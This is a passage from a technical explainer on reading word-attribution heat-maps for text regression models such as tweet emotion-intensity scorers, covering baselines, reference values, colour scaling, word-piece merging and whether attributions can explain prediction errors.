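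Default settings may also use too few samples or steps. Poché and colleagues give 10 to 100 forward passes or 5 to 20 gradient computations as typical for one explanation, well below LIME's usual 5,000 copies. For LIME and for Shapley values estimated from random orders, a second run with a different random seed shows how much of the map is noise. For integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, the attributions plus the base value should roughly equal the prediction. If they clearly differ, there were too few steps, the method does not support part of the network, or the attributions were computed for the wrong output.

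## What are the word scores measured against?

Suppose an anger regressor scores the tweet "bit annoyed today tbh" at 0.56. Like the model that scored "still furious lol", it adds a fixed amount for each word, and it gives four padding symbols a score of 0.30. With this blank text as the baseline, the word scores must add up to +0.26. A user could instead use a sample of other four-word tweets as the baseline. If the model scores those tweets at 0.58 on average, with each word adding an average of 0.07, the word scores must add up to −0.02.

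| Baseline input | Base value | bit | annoyed | today | tbh | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank text | 0.30 | +0.02 | +0.18 | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.26 |
| Other tweets | 0.58 | −0.05 | +0.11 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.02 |

All four words are red when measured against the blank text, but three of them are blue when measured against the other tweets. The model, the tweet and the prediction are the same in both rows. Both maps are correct, because the first explains why the tweet scores higher than a blank text and the second explains why it scores slightly lower than a typical tweet.

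### Why a regressor has no natural zero

This ambiguity is less of a problem for classifiers. A classifier that sorts tweets into "angry" and "not angry" has a decision boundary, the output level at which its answer flips, so asking "why angry?" already means asking "why angry rather than not angry?" A regressor has no such level, so someone who sees 0.56 may want to know why it isn't 0, why it isn't 0.5, or why it is so far below another tweet's 0.80. Letzgus and colleagues therefore argue that the user's question must include a reference value, the output level to compare the prediction with. They advise against applying methods made for classifiers to regressors unchanged, because many of these methods explain the output relative to zero, sometimes only implicitly.

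Zero is an odd reference for emotion intensity. On the 2017 scale, a tweet scores 0 only if every annotator picked it as the least angry in every set that included it. A reference of 0.5 is more natural because the scoring method makes the average about 0.5.

Letzgus and colleagues also want attributions to keep the unit of the prediction, so that an explanation of a price is in dollars. This requires a method with completeness and a model output in the original unit, so a developer who trained on standardized scores should convert the output back before explaining it. Emotion intensity has no physical unit, but the 2017 scores can be interpreted in terms of judgements. An attribution of +0.05 corresponds to a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of "most angry" picks minus the share of "least angry" picks, or 2.4 of a tweet's 24 judgements.

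### The auction

Letzgus and colleagues illustrate the effect of the reference value with an auction. Two people bid 1,100 and 900 for an item, and the price is the higher bid, 1,100. With a reference of 0, their Shapley values are 650 and 450. Each bidder gets roughly half of the credit because either bid alone would have raised the price far above zero.

Now suppose that the seller values the item at 1,000 and will not sell for less. The seller wants to know where the profit of 100 comes from, and the answer is that all of it comes from the higher bidder. One can't get this answer by adjusting the old scores until they have the right sum:

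| | Bidder at 1,100 | Bidder at 900 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference 0 | 650 | 450 | 1,100 |
| Same scores, scaled down | 59 | 41 | 100 |
| Same scores, each lowered by 500 | 150 | −50 | 100 |
| Reference 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

An anger regressor whose score depends mostly on the strongest word in a tweet would behave like the auction. If a tweet contained both "annoyed" and "furious", the two words would share the credit for raising the score above zero, but "annoyed" might get none for raising it above 0.7.

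Turning the regressor into a classifier that only decides whether the price exceeds 1,000 doesn't solve the problem either. Letzgus and colleagues point out that many functions cross 1,000 at the same place. If P is the price, P²/1,000 is one of them, and at a price of 1,100 the seller's profit would come out as 210 instead of 100.

### Putting a reference value into the computation

Subtracting the reference value from the model's output gives a new function to explain,

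g(text) = f(text) − reference value.

Methods that remove words or follow gradients then need a baseline input for which g is zero. For a reference of 0.5, that means a text the model scores at 0.5. There are many such texts, and each can give a different map. One can average the maps over a sample of these texts, as Deep SHAP does with its background set. If the reference lies between the base value and the prediction, one can also keep the old baseline and replace negative values of g with zero. The last row of the auction table comes from this clipping, which Letzgus and colleagues say can introduce some bias.

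Relevance propagation works without a baseline input, and the subtraction barely changes its word scores because it alters only the constant in the last layer, which isn't assigned to any word. Letzgus and colleagues offer two remedies.

Retraining fits a new network to g, using only training examples whose values of g lie within a chosen band. The developer should freeze the constant in the last layer, because the network could otherwise fit g just by shifting that constant. Retraining takes a lot of computation if users ask about many reference values. The new network may also reach the same predictions in a different way, in which case its map doesn't explain the original model.

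Restructuring rewrites the last layers without changing any prediction. Let a₁, a₂, … be the activations that enter the last layer, w₁, w₂, … their weights and b the constant. Then

prediction − reference value = Σ (aⱼ − ãⱼ) wⱼ + b,

where the amounts ãⱼ are chosen so that Σ ãⱼwⱼ equals the reference value. Many choices are possible. Letzgus and colleagues set ãⱼ to aⱼ − t, or to zero if that is negative, with the same t for every activation. At most t of each activation is then left to explain, so the reference value absorbs most of the large activations, which tend to represent coarse effects.

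In the auction, the price equals half the sum of the bids plus half the gap between them, or 1,000 + 100. With a reference of 1,000, t is 100, and the sum and the gap contribute 50 each, so the gap accounts for half of the result instead of one eleventh. A further step splits each neuron into three so that the usual propagation rules still apply.

This version of restructuring needs a ReLU layer followed by a linear layer. The standard regression set-up for DistilBERT has this form, but those for BERT and RoBERTa use tanh instead of ReLU before the last layer. Anyone using BERT or RoBERTa would have to retrain the model or change the method.

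Letzgus and colleagues tested both remedies on five small non-text datasets with 4 to 13 inputs, where they could compute Shapley values (with clipping) as the standard. They measured the squared error of the attributions, scaled so that random attributions with the right sum would score 1. Compared with scaling the old scores, restructuring reduced the error by over 22 per cent and retraining reduced it by 17 per cent. Shifting the old scores was usually worse than random. On one synthetic dataset with a middling reference value, the errors were 0.22 for scaling, 0.15 for retraining and 0.12 for restructuring. But on Boston house prices with a high reference value, even restructuring had an error of 0.61.

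They also explained a network that estimates age from photographs. For a 96-year-old, the whole face contributed to the prediction being above 10, but mainly the area around the eyes contributed to it being above 80. As the reference value gets closer to the prediction, the explanation shifts from mostly obvious features of the input to its details.

### Explaining one range of scores

A later method, *XpertAI* (Letzgus, Müller and Montavon, 2024), divides the model's output scale into slices of equal width, called range experts. With slices of 0.2, a prediction of 0.56 becomes 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.16 + 0 + 0. To find out why the tweet scored above 0.4, the user adds up the slices above 0.4 and explains their total of 0.16 with an ordinary attribution method. With integrated gradients, the calculation for each slice includes slopes only from the part of the path where the model's output lies inside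 that slice.

In the auction example, slices of 1,000 divide the price of 1,100 into a lower slice of 1,000 and an upper slice of 100. The two bidders' Shapley values are 550 and 450 for the lower slice, and 100 and 0 for the upper one. These add up to the original 650 and 450, but they also show at which price level each bidder mattered. A program can store the attributions for every slice and combine them when a user asks a new question. For relevance propagation, slicing the output is not enough, so the researchers train a substitute for the last part of the network.

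In one test, a small network predicted the ratings of about 1,700 Spanish red wines. Ordinary integrated gradients ranked price as by far the most important reason for an excellent rating. Price mattered much less in the comparison with average wines, and hardly at all in the one with good wines.

Another test used faces that a network judged to be over 77. The ordinary map gave the mouth a positive score, but the map for the top range gave it a negative one. The researchers then covered each mouth with an average, younger-looking one, and the predicted age rose for many of the faces, as the negative score implied. An ordinary map can therefore give a feature the wrong sign when the question is about the top of the scale.

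They also measured faithfulness on five datasets by replacing inputs in order of their attributions and tracking the output. Slicing improved the result by 2.5 to 51 per cent for relevance propagation and by 2 to 11 per cent for integrated gradients. The replacement values came from examples near the reference value, so the test favours attributions that explain the difference from that value. These datasets contained no text either, and it is not known whether the gains carry over to tweets.

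### Zero, mask, padding or mean

Most heat-maps of text use a blank baseline, and "blank" can mean several things. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients, recommends a baseline that carries no signal and that the model scores close to zero. With such a baseline, the attributions add up to roughly the whole prediction, and a reader can ignore the baseline.

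These two recommendations conflict for an emotion-intensity regressor. When it has no information, a model trained to minimize squared error should predict the average true score, about 0.5 on the 2017 scale. A text needs clear signs of calm to score near 0, and those signs are themselves a signal.

The conflict is smaller for BERTAgent, a regressor built on RoBERTa. It scores texts for agency, meaning a focus on setting and achieving goals, and its scores run from negative to positive with zero as the neutral point. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, compared four baselines for this model. They kept the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, and replaced the embedding of every other token with one of the following:

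- zeros;
- the embedding of the mask token, which stands for a hidden word when RoBERTa learns to fill in gaps;
- the embedding of the padding token;
- the mean of all the embeddings in RoBERTa's vocabulary.

The 4,735 test texts included film-review sentences, tweets about COVID-19 and 300 tweets of at most five words from the 2018 competition on emotion in tweets. The model's output on the blank baselines depended on their length. With the padding and mean baselines, the output peaked for short texts and levelled off at a high value for long ones. With the mask-token baseline, it stayed fairly constant. The zero baseline gave outputs closer to zero than the mask-token baseline did at every length, and closer than the padding and mean baselines did except at around 10 to 20 tokens.

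Two tweets of different lengths can therefore have different base values even if the user picks "padding" for both. The mask baseline could be more useful than the zero baseline for comparing maps because its outputs are steadier, even though they are larger.

Aghababaei and colleagues also checked how far the prediction moved when they removed the top-ranked words (comprehensiveness) and when they kept only those words (sufficiency). The mask baseline did slightly but consistently worse than the other three, which were about equal. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted artificial cue words in the training data of text classifiers and looked for them with attribution methods. They warn that details such as the baseline can significantly affect how well a method performs.

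### How many steps

To choose the number of steps for integrated gradients, Aghababaei and colleagues measured how far the attributions fell short of completeness:

error = |sum of attributions − (prediction − base value)| / |prediction − base value|.

They tried 50, 100, 300, 700 and 1,000 steps. The error was smallest with the mask baseline, slightly larger with zeros, and largest with padding and the mean. It fell little beyond 300 steps, especially with zeros and the mask token. They settled on the zero baseline and 300 steps, which is the top of the usual range. Sundararajan and colleagues found that range enough to bring the sum within 5 per cent, though they used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation model.

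Using more than 50 steps barely changed comprehensiveness or sufficiency. So 50 steps may be enough to find the most important words, but more are needed if the word scores have to add up to the correct total.

The required accuracy also depends on the baseline. If the attributions for "bit annoyed today tbh" miss their target by 0.01, the error is 4 per cent of the target when the baseline is the blank text (target +0.26) and 50 per cent when the baseline is the other tweets (target −0.02).

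### Can the model sensibly score a blank?

Every word score depends on the 0.30 that the model returns for four padding symbols. A regressor returns a number for any input, even one that isn't text, so the 0.30 doesn't mean that the symbols express mild anger. If the model wasn't trained on such inputs, there is no reason to treat the number as a meaningful anger score.

Sundararajan and colleagues concede that an all-zero embedding is not a valid input for a text network, since no word has one. But they found that it works well as a baseline, and they suggest this is because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding would represent a word with no importance. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020), however, reports an example in which integrated gradients showed no clear pattern, suggests that the zero baseline may be to blame,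 and calls the choice of a better one an open problem.

Padding is a real token, but text models normally ignore it, so they have little chance to learn a meaning for it. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) objects that the untrained padding embedding could happen to be close to the embedding of a meaningful word. That word would hardly differ from the padding baseline, so integrated gradients could give it a score near zero even if the model relied on it.

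The same paper recommends the mask token, which has learned to stand in for any word. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, agree, and they report a model's output on rows of mask or padding tokens:

| Number of tokens | 1 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Padding | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

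Here the mask token gives an output of almost zero for texts of 25 tokens or more, but neither the mask token nor zeros give a neutral output for very short texts. With BERTAgent, zeros came closer to neutral than the mask token did, so users need to check which is closer for their own model.

A row of only mask tokens is also an unusual input. BERT and RoBERTa learned to fill gaps in texts with about 15 per cent of the tokens selected for prediction, and training them further as regressors normally involves no masks. Steerling-8B, the language model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem because it learned to restore texts with anything from none to all of the tokens masked. A developer could try something similar with an emotion regressor by masking random words while training it on the true scores. The model would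 then learn to return roughly the average score when every word is masked.

Another solution is to use real language as the baseline. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) recommends baselines that fit the context and stay within natural data. In its example, a sentence about a lawyer called Dave, the software can replace his name with other common first names. Similarly, one could replace "annoyed" with other adjectives to see how much it matters compared with them. Random words from other tweets are easier to get, but they can produce nonsense when mixed with the original words.

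For emotion intensity, a sample of whole tweets from the annotated pool seems the best default, despite those odd mixtures. Annotators scored each tweet by comparing it with others from the pool, and the map would then be based on the same kind of comparison. A blank baseline is still useful for finding every word that moves the score away from the model's output on an empty text.

### What to print beside the map

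Sarpong and Commey argue that changing the baseline changes the question being asked, so it is not a fault that attributions depend on it. They fault researchers who don't name their baseline or who present one map as the only correct one. They cite a finding that, for the same model and prediction, switching integrated gradients from a zero baseline to a mean baseline can flip the sign of most inputs' attributions.

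Their reporting checklist includes the output being explained, the baseline, and the number of steps or samples. For a regressor, the report should also include the base value and the sum of the word scores, so that readers can check the arithmetic. If the user asked about a particular reference value, the caption should include that value and how it was used in the computation.

A caption for the second map of "bit annoyed today tbh" could read: "Predicted anger 0.56. Baseline: 200 random four-word tweets from the training data, average prediction 0.58. Word scores add up to −0.02." For a blank baseline, the caption should include the token or embedding that replaced the words and the base value at that tweet's length.

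## How are the maps drawn and read beside true and predicted scores?

In 2020 Senarath and Thayasivam published a table of 16 tweets, each with a word heat-map, a true intensity score and a predicted one. Eight of the predictions were close and eight were far off. Readers can compare the maps of the good and bad predictions, and any differences may show what went wrong. But the maps display attributions as colours, and converting them can remove information that the comparison needs.

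### The sixteen tweets

The maps explain a neural network with two parts: a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes the words in order and carries information forward, and a convolutional network, which detects patterns in short runs of neighbouring words. The combined network ends in a sigmoid. Senarath and Thayasivam combined the two parts to sort tweets by emotion, then extended the work to intensity with transfer learning, which reuses what a network learned on one task for another.

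They computed the attributions with Deep SHAP, which compares a text with a background set of other texts. Then they divided each attribution by the largest one in the same tweet, ignoring its sign:

colour value of word i = attribution of word i / largest absolute attribution in the tweet.

The results lie between −1 and 1. Blue marks the words that raised the score and red marks those that lowered it.

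This network's predictions had an average correlation of 0.7083 with the true scores. A stronger, combined system in the same study reached 0.7981, but the maps don't explain its predictions. It may have scored some of the eight badly predicted tweets well, so we can learn little from the maps about the errors of the study's best system.

The predictions miss the true scores by 0.007 to 0.049 in the good half of the table and by 0.268 to 0.388 in the bad half. In the bad half, for example, "the possibilities terrify me" has a true score of 0.911 and a prediction of 0.562, a residual of +0.349. One annotator switching a pick can cause a miss of about 0.049 on the 2017 scale, but a miss of 0.349 would take more than eight switches, so annotation noise is unlikely to explain it.

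All 16 predictions are too low. If a model erred equally often in both directions, 16 randomly drawn tweets would all come out too low about once in 65,000 tries. Either the network tends to underestimate tweets like these, as a model does with intense tweets when its predictions stay too close to the middle of the scale, or the selection favoured underestimates. The tweets are chosen examples, so readers can't tell from the table which explanation is right. The table also doesn't show what the map of an overestimate looks like.

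Senarath and Thayasivam conclude that certain keywords and emoji play a major role in the predictions and that the model uses context. The maps are weak evidence for both claims, though both may well be true.

Dividing by the largest attribution puts at least one word in every tweet at full colour, even if all the words hardly affected the network's output, so every map will seem to contain a keyword with a major role. If the deepest colour keeps landing on emotional words, that suggests Deep SHAP ranks those words above their neighbours, but it doesn't show that they moved the score far.

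A word can have different shades in different tweets even when the model ignores context, because each attribution is divided by the largest one in its tweet. Suppose a model always adds 0.10 for "scared", whatever the other words are. "Scared" gets a colour value of 1 in a tweet whose next strongest word has +0.05, but 0.5 in a tweet that also contains a word with +0.20. To check whether the model uses context, one would have to compare the attributions before the division, or put the same word into several sentences and see how the score changes.

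The study reports no background set, so the base value is unknown. It also reports no numerical comparison of the good and bad halves, and no deletion test, which would check whether the score falls when the highlighted words are removed. The table shows only which words Deep SHAP ranked highest in 16 chosen tweets, and in which direction they pushed the score predicted by a network of middling accuracy.

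### Two different tweets, one map

The cost of the division is easiest to see with two invented tweets of two words each, both with a base value of 0.50.

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Sum | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet A | +0.20 | −0.05 | +0.15 | 0.65 |
| Tweet B | +0.02 | −0.005 | +0.015 | 0.515 |
| Either tweet after the division | 1 | −0.25 | +0.75 | |

The words in tweet A moved the score ten times as far as those in tweet B, but the two maps are identical. Any two tweets whose attributions differ only by a common factor also get identical maps.

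This is a particular problem for a table of errors. By completeness, the prediction is the base value plus the sum of the attributions, so

residual = true score − base value − sum of attributions.

When a prediction is too low, the base value and the word scores added up to too little. The division removes the size of that sum, so a reader of the 16 maps can't check the most obvious explanation for the bad half, which is that its words moved the score less than the words in the good half did.

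The scores are divided because an intensity regressor's raw attributions are often too small to show up as colour. Captum, for example, draws a text map from values between −1 and 1, with white for 0 and a lightness of 50 per cent for +1. Raw scores of +0.20 and +0.02 would get a lightness of 90 and 99 per cent, and −0.005 would round to plain white, so tweet A would be faintly tinted and tweet B practically blank.

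The Captum library's tutorial for film reviews, *IMDB TorchText Interpret*, instead divides each word score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores, which gives both invented tweets +0.97 and −0.24. The tutorial also prints an "attribution score" beside each map. This is the sum of the word scores after the division, and it would be 0.73 for both tweets. Readers can easily mistake it for the prediction minus the base value. It also grows with the length of the text. If all the words have equal positive attributions, a four-word text gets a total of 2 (0.5 per word) and a sixteen-word text gets 4 (0.25 per word), whatever the predictions were.

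shapiq, a Python library for Shapley values and interactions, also divides each text's scores by that text's maximum by default. Its max_score option replaces the maximum with a number the user chooses, so that several sentences can share a scale. SHAP's *text plot* uses a shared scale automatically when the user passes several texts together, and its cmax setting lets the user fix the top of the colour scale by hand.

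Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) describe a scaling problem with heat-maps of barley grains in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*. Their networks were used to detect damage such as pink fusarium, a fungal infection. When the researchers scaled each map separately, the strongest pixel in every image got the same shade, even though the underlying values could differ drastically. Their remedy is to divide all the maps in the set by the same number.

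If that divisor is the largest attribution in the set, one extreme value can distort the map. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that without clipping, such outliers make everything else in a map seem about equally important. Tětková and colleagues use the 99th percentile instead. Suppose the largest word score in a set of tweets is 0.60 and the 99th percentile is 0.20. A word with +0.06 gets a tenth of the full colour when divided by the largest score and three tenths when divided by the 99th percentile. The drawback of using the percentile is that the top one per cent of words all look the same, so a word with 0.25 has the same shade as one with 0.60.

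A shared scale makes some maps nearly blank. These maps are best left as they are, because they correctly show that the words in the tweet barely changed the score. Captum's code for images prints a warning when a user tries to scale values very close to zero, since the result may mislead, but its code for text has no such check.

### Which way is red?

The colours mean different things in different tools. Google's Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT), a program for inspecting language models, uses red for negative scores and green for positive ones, according to LIT's *Salience Maps for Text*. Other tools use red for positive scores.

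| | Raises the score | Lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | red | blue |
| shapiq | red | blue |
| Captum | green | red |
| LIT | green | red |
| Senarath and Thayasivam | blue | red |

The values in the 2020 table come from a SHAP method, but someone used to SHAP's own plots would read every map in it backwards, so the legend matters more here than in most figures.

Legends can mislead too. Captum's legend has three squares labelled "Negative", "Neutral" and "Positive", with no numbers. For an anger regressor, "furious" would be a positive word because it raises the score, but a reader could easily think the label describes the emotion. "Raises the anger score" is a clearer label than "Positive".

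The two ends of a colour scale may also differ in strength. In Captum's text maps, lightness falls to 50 per cent for +1 but only to 60 per cent for −1, so a word with −0.5 is as pale as one with +0.4. When a model underestimates a tweet's intensity, the map slightly fades the words that pulled the score down.

For some languages, the plots display the text incorrectly. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* focuses on Urdu, Arabic, Hebrew and Persian, which are written from right to left, and describes a test in which text-recognition software read 200 words per language back from the plots. With the default settings, the character error rates were between 0.82 and 0.98, so the labels were practically illegible even though the attributions were correct. In mid-2026, an update to the plotting library Matplotlib fixed the default for Arabic and Persian but reversed the text for people who had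 already installed a common workaround.

### From hundreds of numbers to one colour

To get one score per word, gradient software can add up the attributions of all the numbers in the word's embedding, which preserves completeness. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) lists two other common choices, the mean and the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squares. Here are two invented words with embeddings of four numbers:

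| | Attributions of the four numbers | Sum | Mean | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | +0.10, +0.10, +0.05, +0.05 | +0.30 | +0.075 | 0.16 |
| Word 2 | +0.30, −0.30, +0.10, −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.025 | 0.48 |

By the sum, word 1 matters most and word 2 lowers the score. By the norm, word 2 matters three times as much as word 1, but readers can't tell that it lowers the score. The mean keeps the sign and the ranking but shrinks the scores. With 768 numbers per word, a common size, +0.20 becomes about +0.0003, and the word scores no longer add up to the prediction minus the base value.

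Norms are usual for plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a word and have no natural direction that means "more of this word". LIT draws these unsigned scores in shades of purple so that readers don't mistake them for signed attributions. Bastings and colleagues counted six variants of the plain gradient method alone, from three ways of reducing each word's numbers to one score and two choices of output. For an intensity regressor, the sum is the best choice because the reader needs to know which words pushed the score up and which pushed it down.

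RoBERTa's tokenizer splits "unmotivated" into three pieces, and a map with three shades inside one word is hard to read. Aghababaei and colleagues add up the scores of a word's pieces in their maps for the agency model BERTAgent. This again preserves completeness, though pieces with opposite signs can cancel out. shapiq lets a user keep the separate scores and draws connected pieces without a space between them.

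Splitting also affects comparisons between methods. In LIT, LIME divides the text at spaces and punctuation, while the gradient methods use the model's own pieces. Two maps of the same tweet may then differ only because one divides a word's score among several pieces. Merging the pieces into words before comparing the maps removes that difference.

Some tools merge more than that. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes how LIT users can add up scores over words, sentences or whole paragraphs, which makes the map of a long prompt easier to read. This is rarely necessary for a tweet. SHAP's text plot merges words to save computation. The explainer may run the model fewer times than there are words and treat a stretch of text as one unit. In the documentation's example for a sentiment model, the phrase "Its not The Fisher King,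 but its not crap, either" has a single score of +0.977, which is arguably better than separate colours for "not" and "crap". But another example has one score of +1.306 for a block of 82 tokens, and a reader may think that all 82 contributed when perhaps only three did.

### BERTAgent's tidy maps

Aghababaei and colleagues go further than most in cleaning up their maps. After merging the word pieces, they describe the following steps:

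1. They set to zero every word score whose sign is opposite to that of the text's overall agency score. In one sentence with positive agency, "person" and "lazy" had negative scores, which the researchers thought might confuse readers.
2. They use a grammar parser to group words that depend on the same parent word, and they add up the scores in each group. This joins a negation to the word it negates, as in "not lazy".
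3. They rescale the scores so that the largest equals the model's prediction. A text with weak agency gets a pale map.
4. They leave punctuation uncoloured and hide every score below the average.

Giving "not happy" one colour avoids the misleading red "happy" and can remove disagreement between methods. In the joy example, Shapley values gave the two words −0.275 and +0.075 for the ReLU regressor, while integrated gradients gave −0.35 and +0.15. Both pairs add up to −0.20, which is how far the phrase's score lies below the base value. In longer texts, the pair's total can still vary with the method because other words interact with the pair.

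However, it would be better to group the words before zeroing. If the zeroing comes first, "happy" loses its +0.075 or +0.15 before the addition, and the pair gets −0.275 with one method and −0.35 with the other. The two methods then disagree again, and both totals are too negative.

*The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) compares attribution methods on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. It argues that two methods shouldn't count as disagreeing when they pick different neighbouring words in the same phrase. But the methods agreed with people about as much on phrases as on single words. Grouping words into phrases may make a map easier to read without making it match human judgement any better.

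Zeroing scores of the opposite sign is harder to defend when the goal is to understand a regressor's errors. The tweet "the possibilities terrify me" can again serve as an example, with an invented base value of 0.50 and two invented sets of word scores. In the first set, the words barely affect the prediction. In the second, "terrify" has a large effect, but "possibilities" cancels most of it.

| | the | possibilities | terrify | me | Prediction |
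|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak reaction | 0 | 0 | +0.062 | 0 | 0.562 |
| Cancelled reaction | −0.02 | −0.20 | +0.302 | −0.02 | 0.562 |
| Either one after steps 1, 3 and 4 | | | 0.562 | | 0.562 |

A developer would want to know whether the model reacted weakly to "terrify" or "possibilities" cancelled a stronger reaction. The first suggests that the model never learned much about "terrify", and the second suggests that something is odd about "possibilities". The 2020 study's division would distinguish the two cases by giving "possibilities" 0 in the first and −0.66 in the second. BERTAgent's rules give the words the same values in both cases. They also give "terrify" a value equal to the whole prediction, as if it had produced the score on its own.

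All 16 predictions in the 2020 table were too low, so the first words to check would be those that lowered the score, but these rules would remove them from the map.

The rules have another problem on a scale from 0 to 1. BERTAgent's scores can be negative, and the software uses the sign of the prediction to select which word scores to keep. An emotion-intensity regressor's prediction is never negative, so the same code would delete every word that lowers the score. If a calm tweet scored 0.10 because of "relaxed" and "peaceful", its map would leave out those two words. The code would have to use the sign of the prediction minus the base value instead.

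The third step needs the same correction. It works for BERTAgent because the researchers chose a baseline input with an output near zero. With a base value of 0.50, a tweet that also scores 0.50 would get a half-strength map even though its word attributions sum to zero. Scaling the map to the distance between the prediction and the base value is more sensible, and using a fixed scale for the raw attributions is simpler still.

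*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) also drops negative scores, setting them to zero and rescaling the rest to add up to one, because people generally regard negative attributions as unreliable. The researchers also tried keeping the negative values, but dropping them worked best. However, they were predicting each object's share of people's gaze, which can't be negative, while a word's contribution to an anger score can be.

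Aghababaei and colleagues asked three psychologists to check their maps of 200 texts with clearly positive or negative agency. The psychologists rated how much of the agentic language each map highlighted and how much it highlighted by mistake, from "none" to "all". The maps highlighted most of the agentic language in the vast majority of texts, but had false highlights in about 20 per cent. The ratings were better for short texts and texts with strong agency.

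The experts did not always agree. For correct highlights, Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.66 between two of them, but only 0.21 and 0.27 between the third expert and each of the other two.

This is good evidence that the maps are plausible, but not that they are faithful, because the psychologists compared the colours with their own reading of the text and not with the model's behaviour. The cleaning may even have raised the ratings, since the psychologists would probably have seen a negative score for "person" in a positive sentence as a false highlight. The test also excluded 22 of the 200 texts because at least one expert judged that the model had got the sign of the agency wrong. Those were the clearest errors in the sample, so the ratings don't show how the maps look when the model fails.

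Hiding small scores is the least harmful of these choices, as long as the caption mentions it, but many small scores can add up. In a tweet of 20 words, one word might have a score of +0.10 and the other 19 might have −0.01 each. The average size is about 0.015, so the rule would hide all 19. The map would then show only a word that raised the tweet's score, even though the words together lowered it by 0.09. A line such as "hidden words: −0.19 in total" would prevent the misunderstanding.

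### Reading a map beside the two scores

To bring in the true score, a reader needs two subtractions:

- prediction − base value is what the words added up to;
- true score − base value is what they should have added up to.

For "still furious lol", the base value was 0.40, the prediction 0.70 and the true score 0.45. The words added 0.30 to the base value when they should have added 0.05. Without the base value, a reader would see only a deep red "furious" and a prediction that was too high.

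Each map needs to show its own base value. In the SHAP documentation, three film reviews have base values of −2.17, −0.72 and −2.18, measured in log-odds of a positive review. The first two reviews have similar outputs, −3.73 and −4.13, but the words contributed −1.56 and −3.41 once the base values are subtracted. A reader who saw only the outputs would think the two texts had about the same effect on the model.

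SHAP prints the base value and the model's output on a line above the text, with bars that show how the words account for the difference. According to the documentation, these bars carry much more quantitative information than the colours. In SHAP's description of the bars, "reference value" means the base value, from which the contributions start, whereas Letzgus and colleagues use the term for a value that the user picks.

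Captum's table has columns for the true label, the predicted label and the word map. For a regressor, the two label columns can hold the true and predicted scores, and the "attribution score" column should hold the sum of the raw attributions. LIT supports regressors directly. LIT's *Components and Features* describes scatterplots of predicted scores and error measures against true scores, along with word maps for single texts. One can see where a tweet lies among the others before looking at its colours, which makes it easier to avoid hand-picked examples.

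A map read in this way gives the reader a suspicion to test. Google Research's *The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)* describes a film review that a model got wrong, where "laughable" seems to have raised the positive score. Another example, from LIT's tutorial, shows why such suspicions need testing. A model had judged a review of an actress's performance to be negative, and integrated gradients gave "actress" and "her" clearly positive scores, meaning that they supported the negative verdict. This looked like possible sexism, but changing the words to "actor" and "his" hardly affected the prediction or the word scores.

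Tweets are short enough to print each word's score underneath it, so that the colours only need to guide the eye. With the scale and both scores in the caption, a map of the three-word tweet would need no more than this:

"The true anger score is 0.45, and the model predicted 0.70. The base value, which is the model's score for three padding symbols, is 0.40. From there, 'still' adds 0.10, 'furious' adds 0.35 and 'lol' subtracts 0.15. Red words raise the score and blue words lower it. In every map of this set, full colour means a change of 0.40 or more. No words are hidden."

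## Can word scores explain why a prediction is wrong?

*Exploring Deep Neural Networks and Transfer Learning for Analyzing Emotions in Tweets* (Senarath and Thayasivam, 2020) lists "the possibilities terrify me" among its bad predictions, with a fear score of about 0.56 instead of 0.91. In an invented set of word scores for this prediction, the base value is 0.50, "terrify" adds 0.08, "possibilities" subtracts 0.02 and the other words add nothing, which gives 0.56.

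These scores would be the same if the annotators had given the tweet 0.56, so they don't by themselves explain why the prediction missed by 0.35.

### Why the true score drops out

Idé and Abe (2023), in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, call a method deviation-agnostic if it returns the same attributions whatever the true score is. They prove that integrated gradients, Shapley values and LIME all have this property. That may sound trivial, since none of these methods normally uses the true score. But the proofs also cover a user who deliberately brings it in, by explaining the deviation f(text) − y instead of the prediction f(text), where y is the true score. For any one tweet y is a constant, and it disappears in each method:

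- Integrated gradients depend on the function's slopes, and subtracting a constant doesn't change those.
- Shapley values average differences of the form f(S and i) − f(S). The constant occurs in both terms and cancels.
- In LIME's regression, y joins the intercept c. The squared terms become (f − (y + c) − β₁z₁ − β₂z₂ − …)², so the intercept falls by y and the coefficients stay where they were.

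The cancellation also happens in leaving one word out and in DeepLIFT, which both work with differences in output.

Idé and Abe illustrate the result with a wavy function of two inputs. They take two test points with the same inputs but true values of +1 and −1, so the model's prediction is too low for the first and too high for the second. Integrated gradients, Shapley values and LIME give both points identical scores. Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues report the same for a hat-shaped function in an earlier paper, *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation* (2021). There, LIME's score for the relevant input is −0.29 whether the model has overestimated or underestimated.

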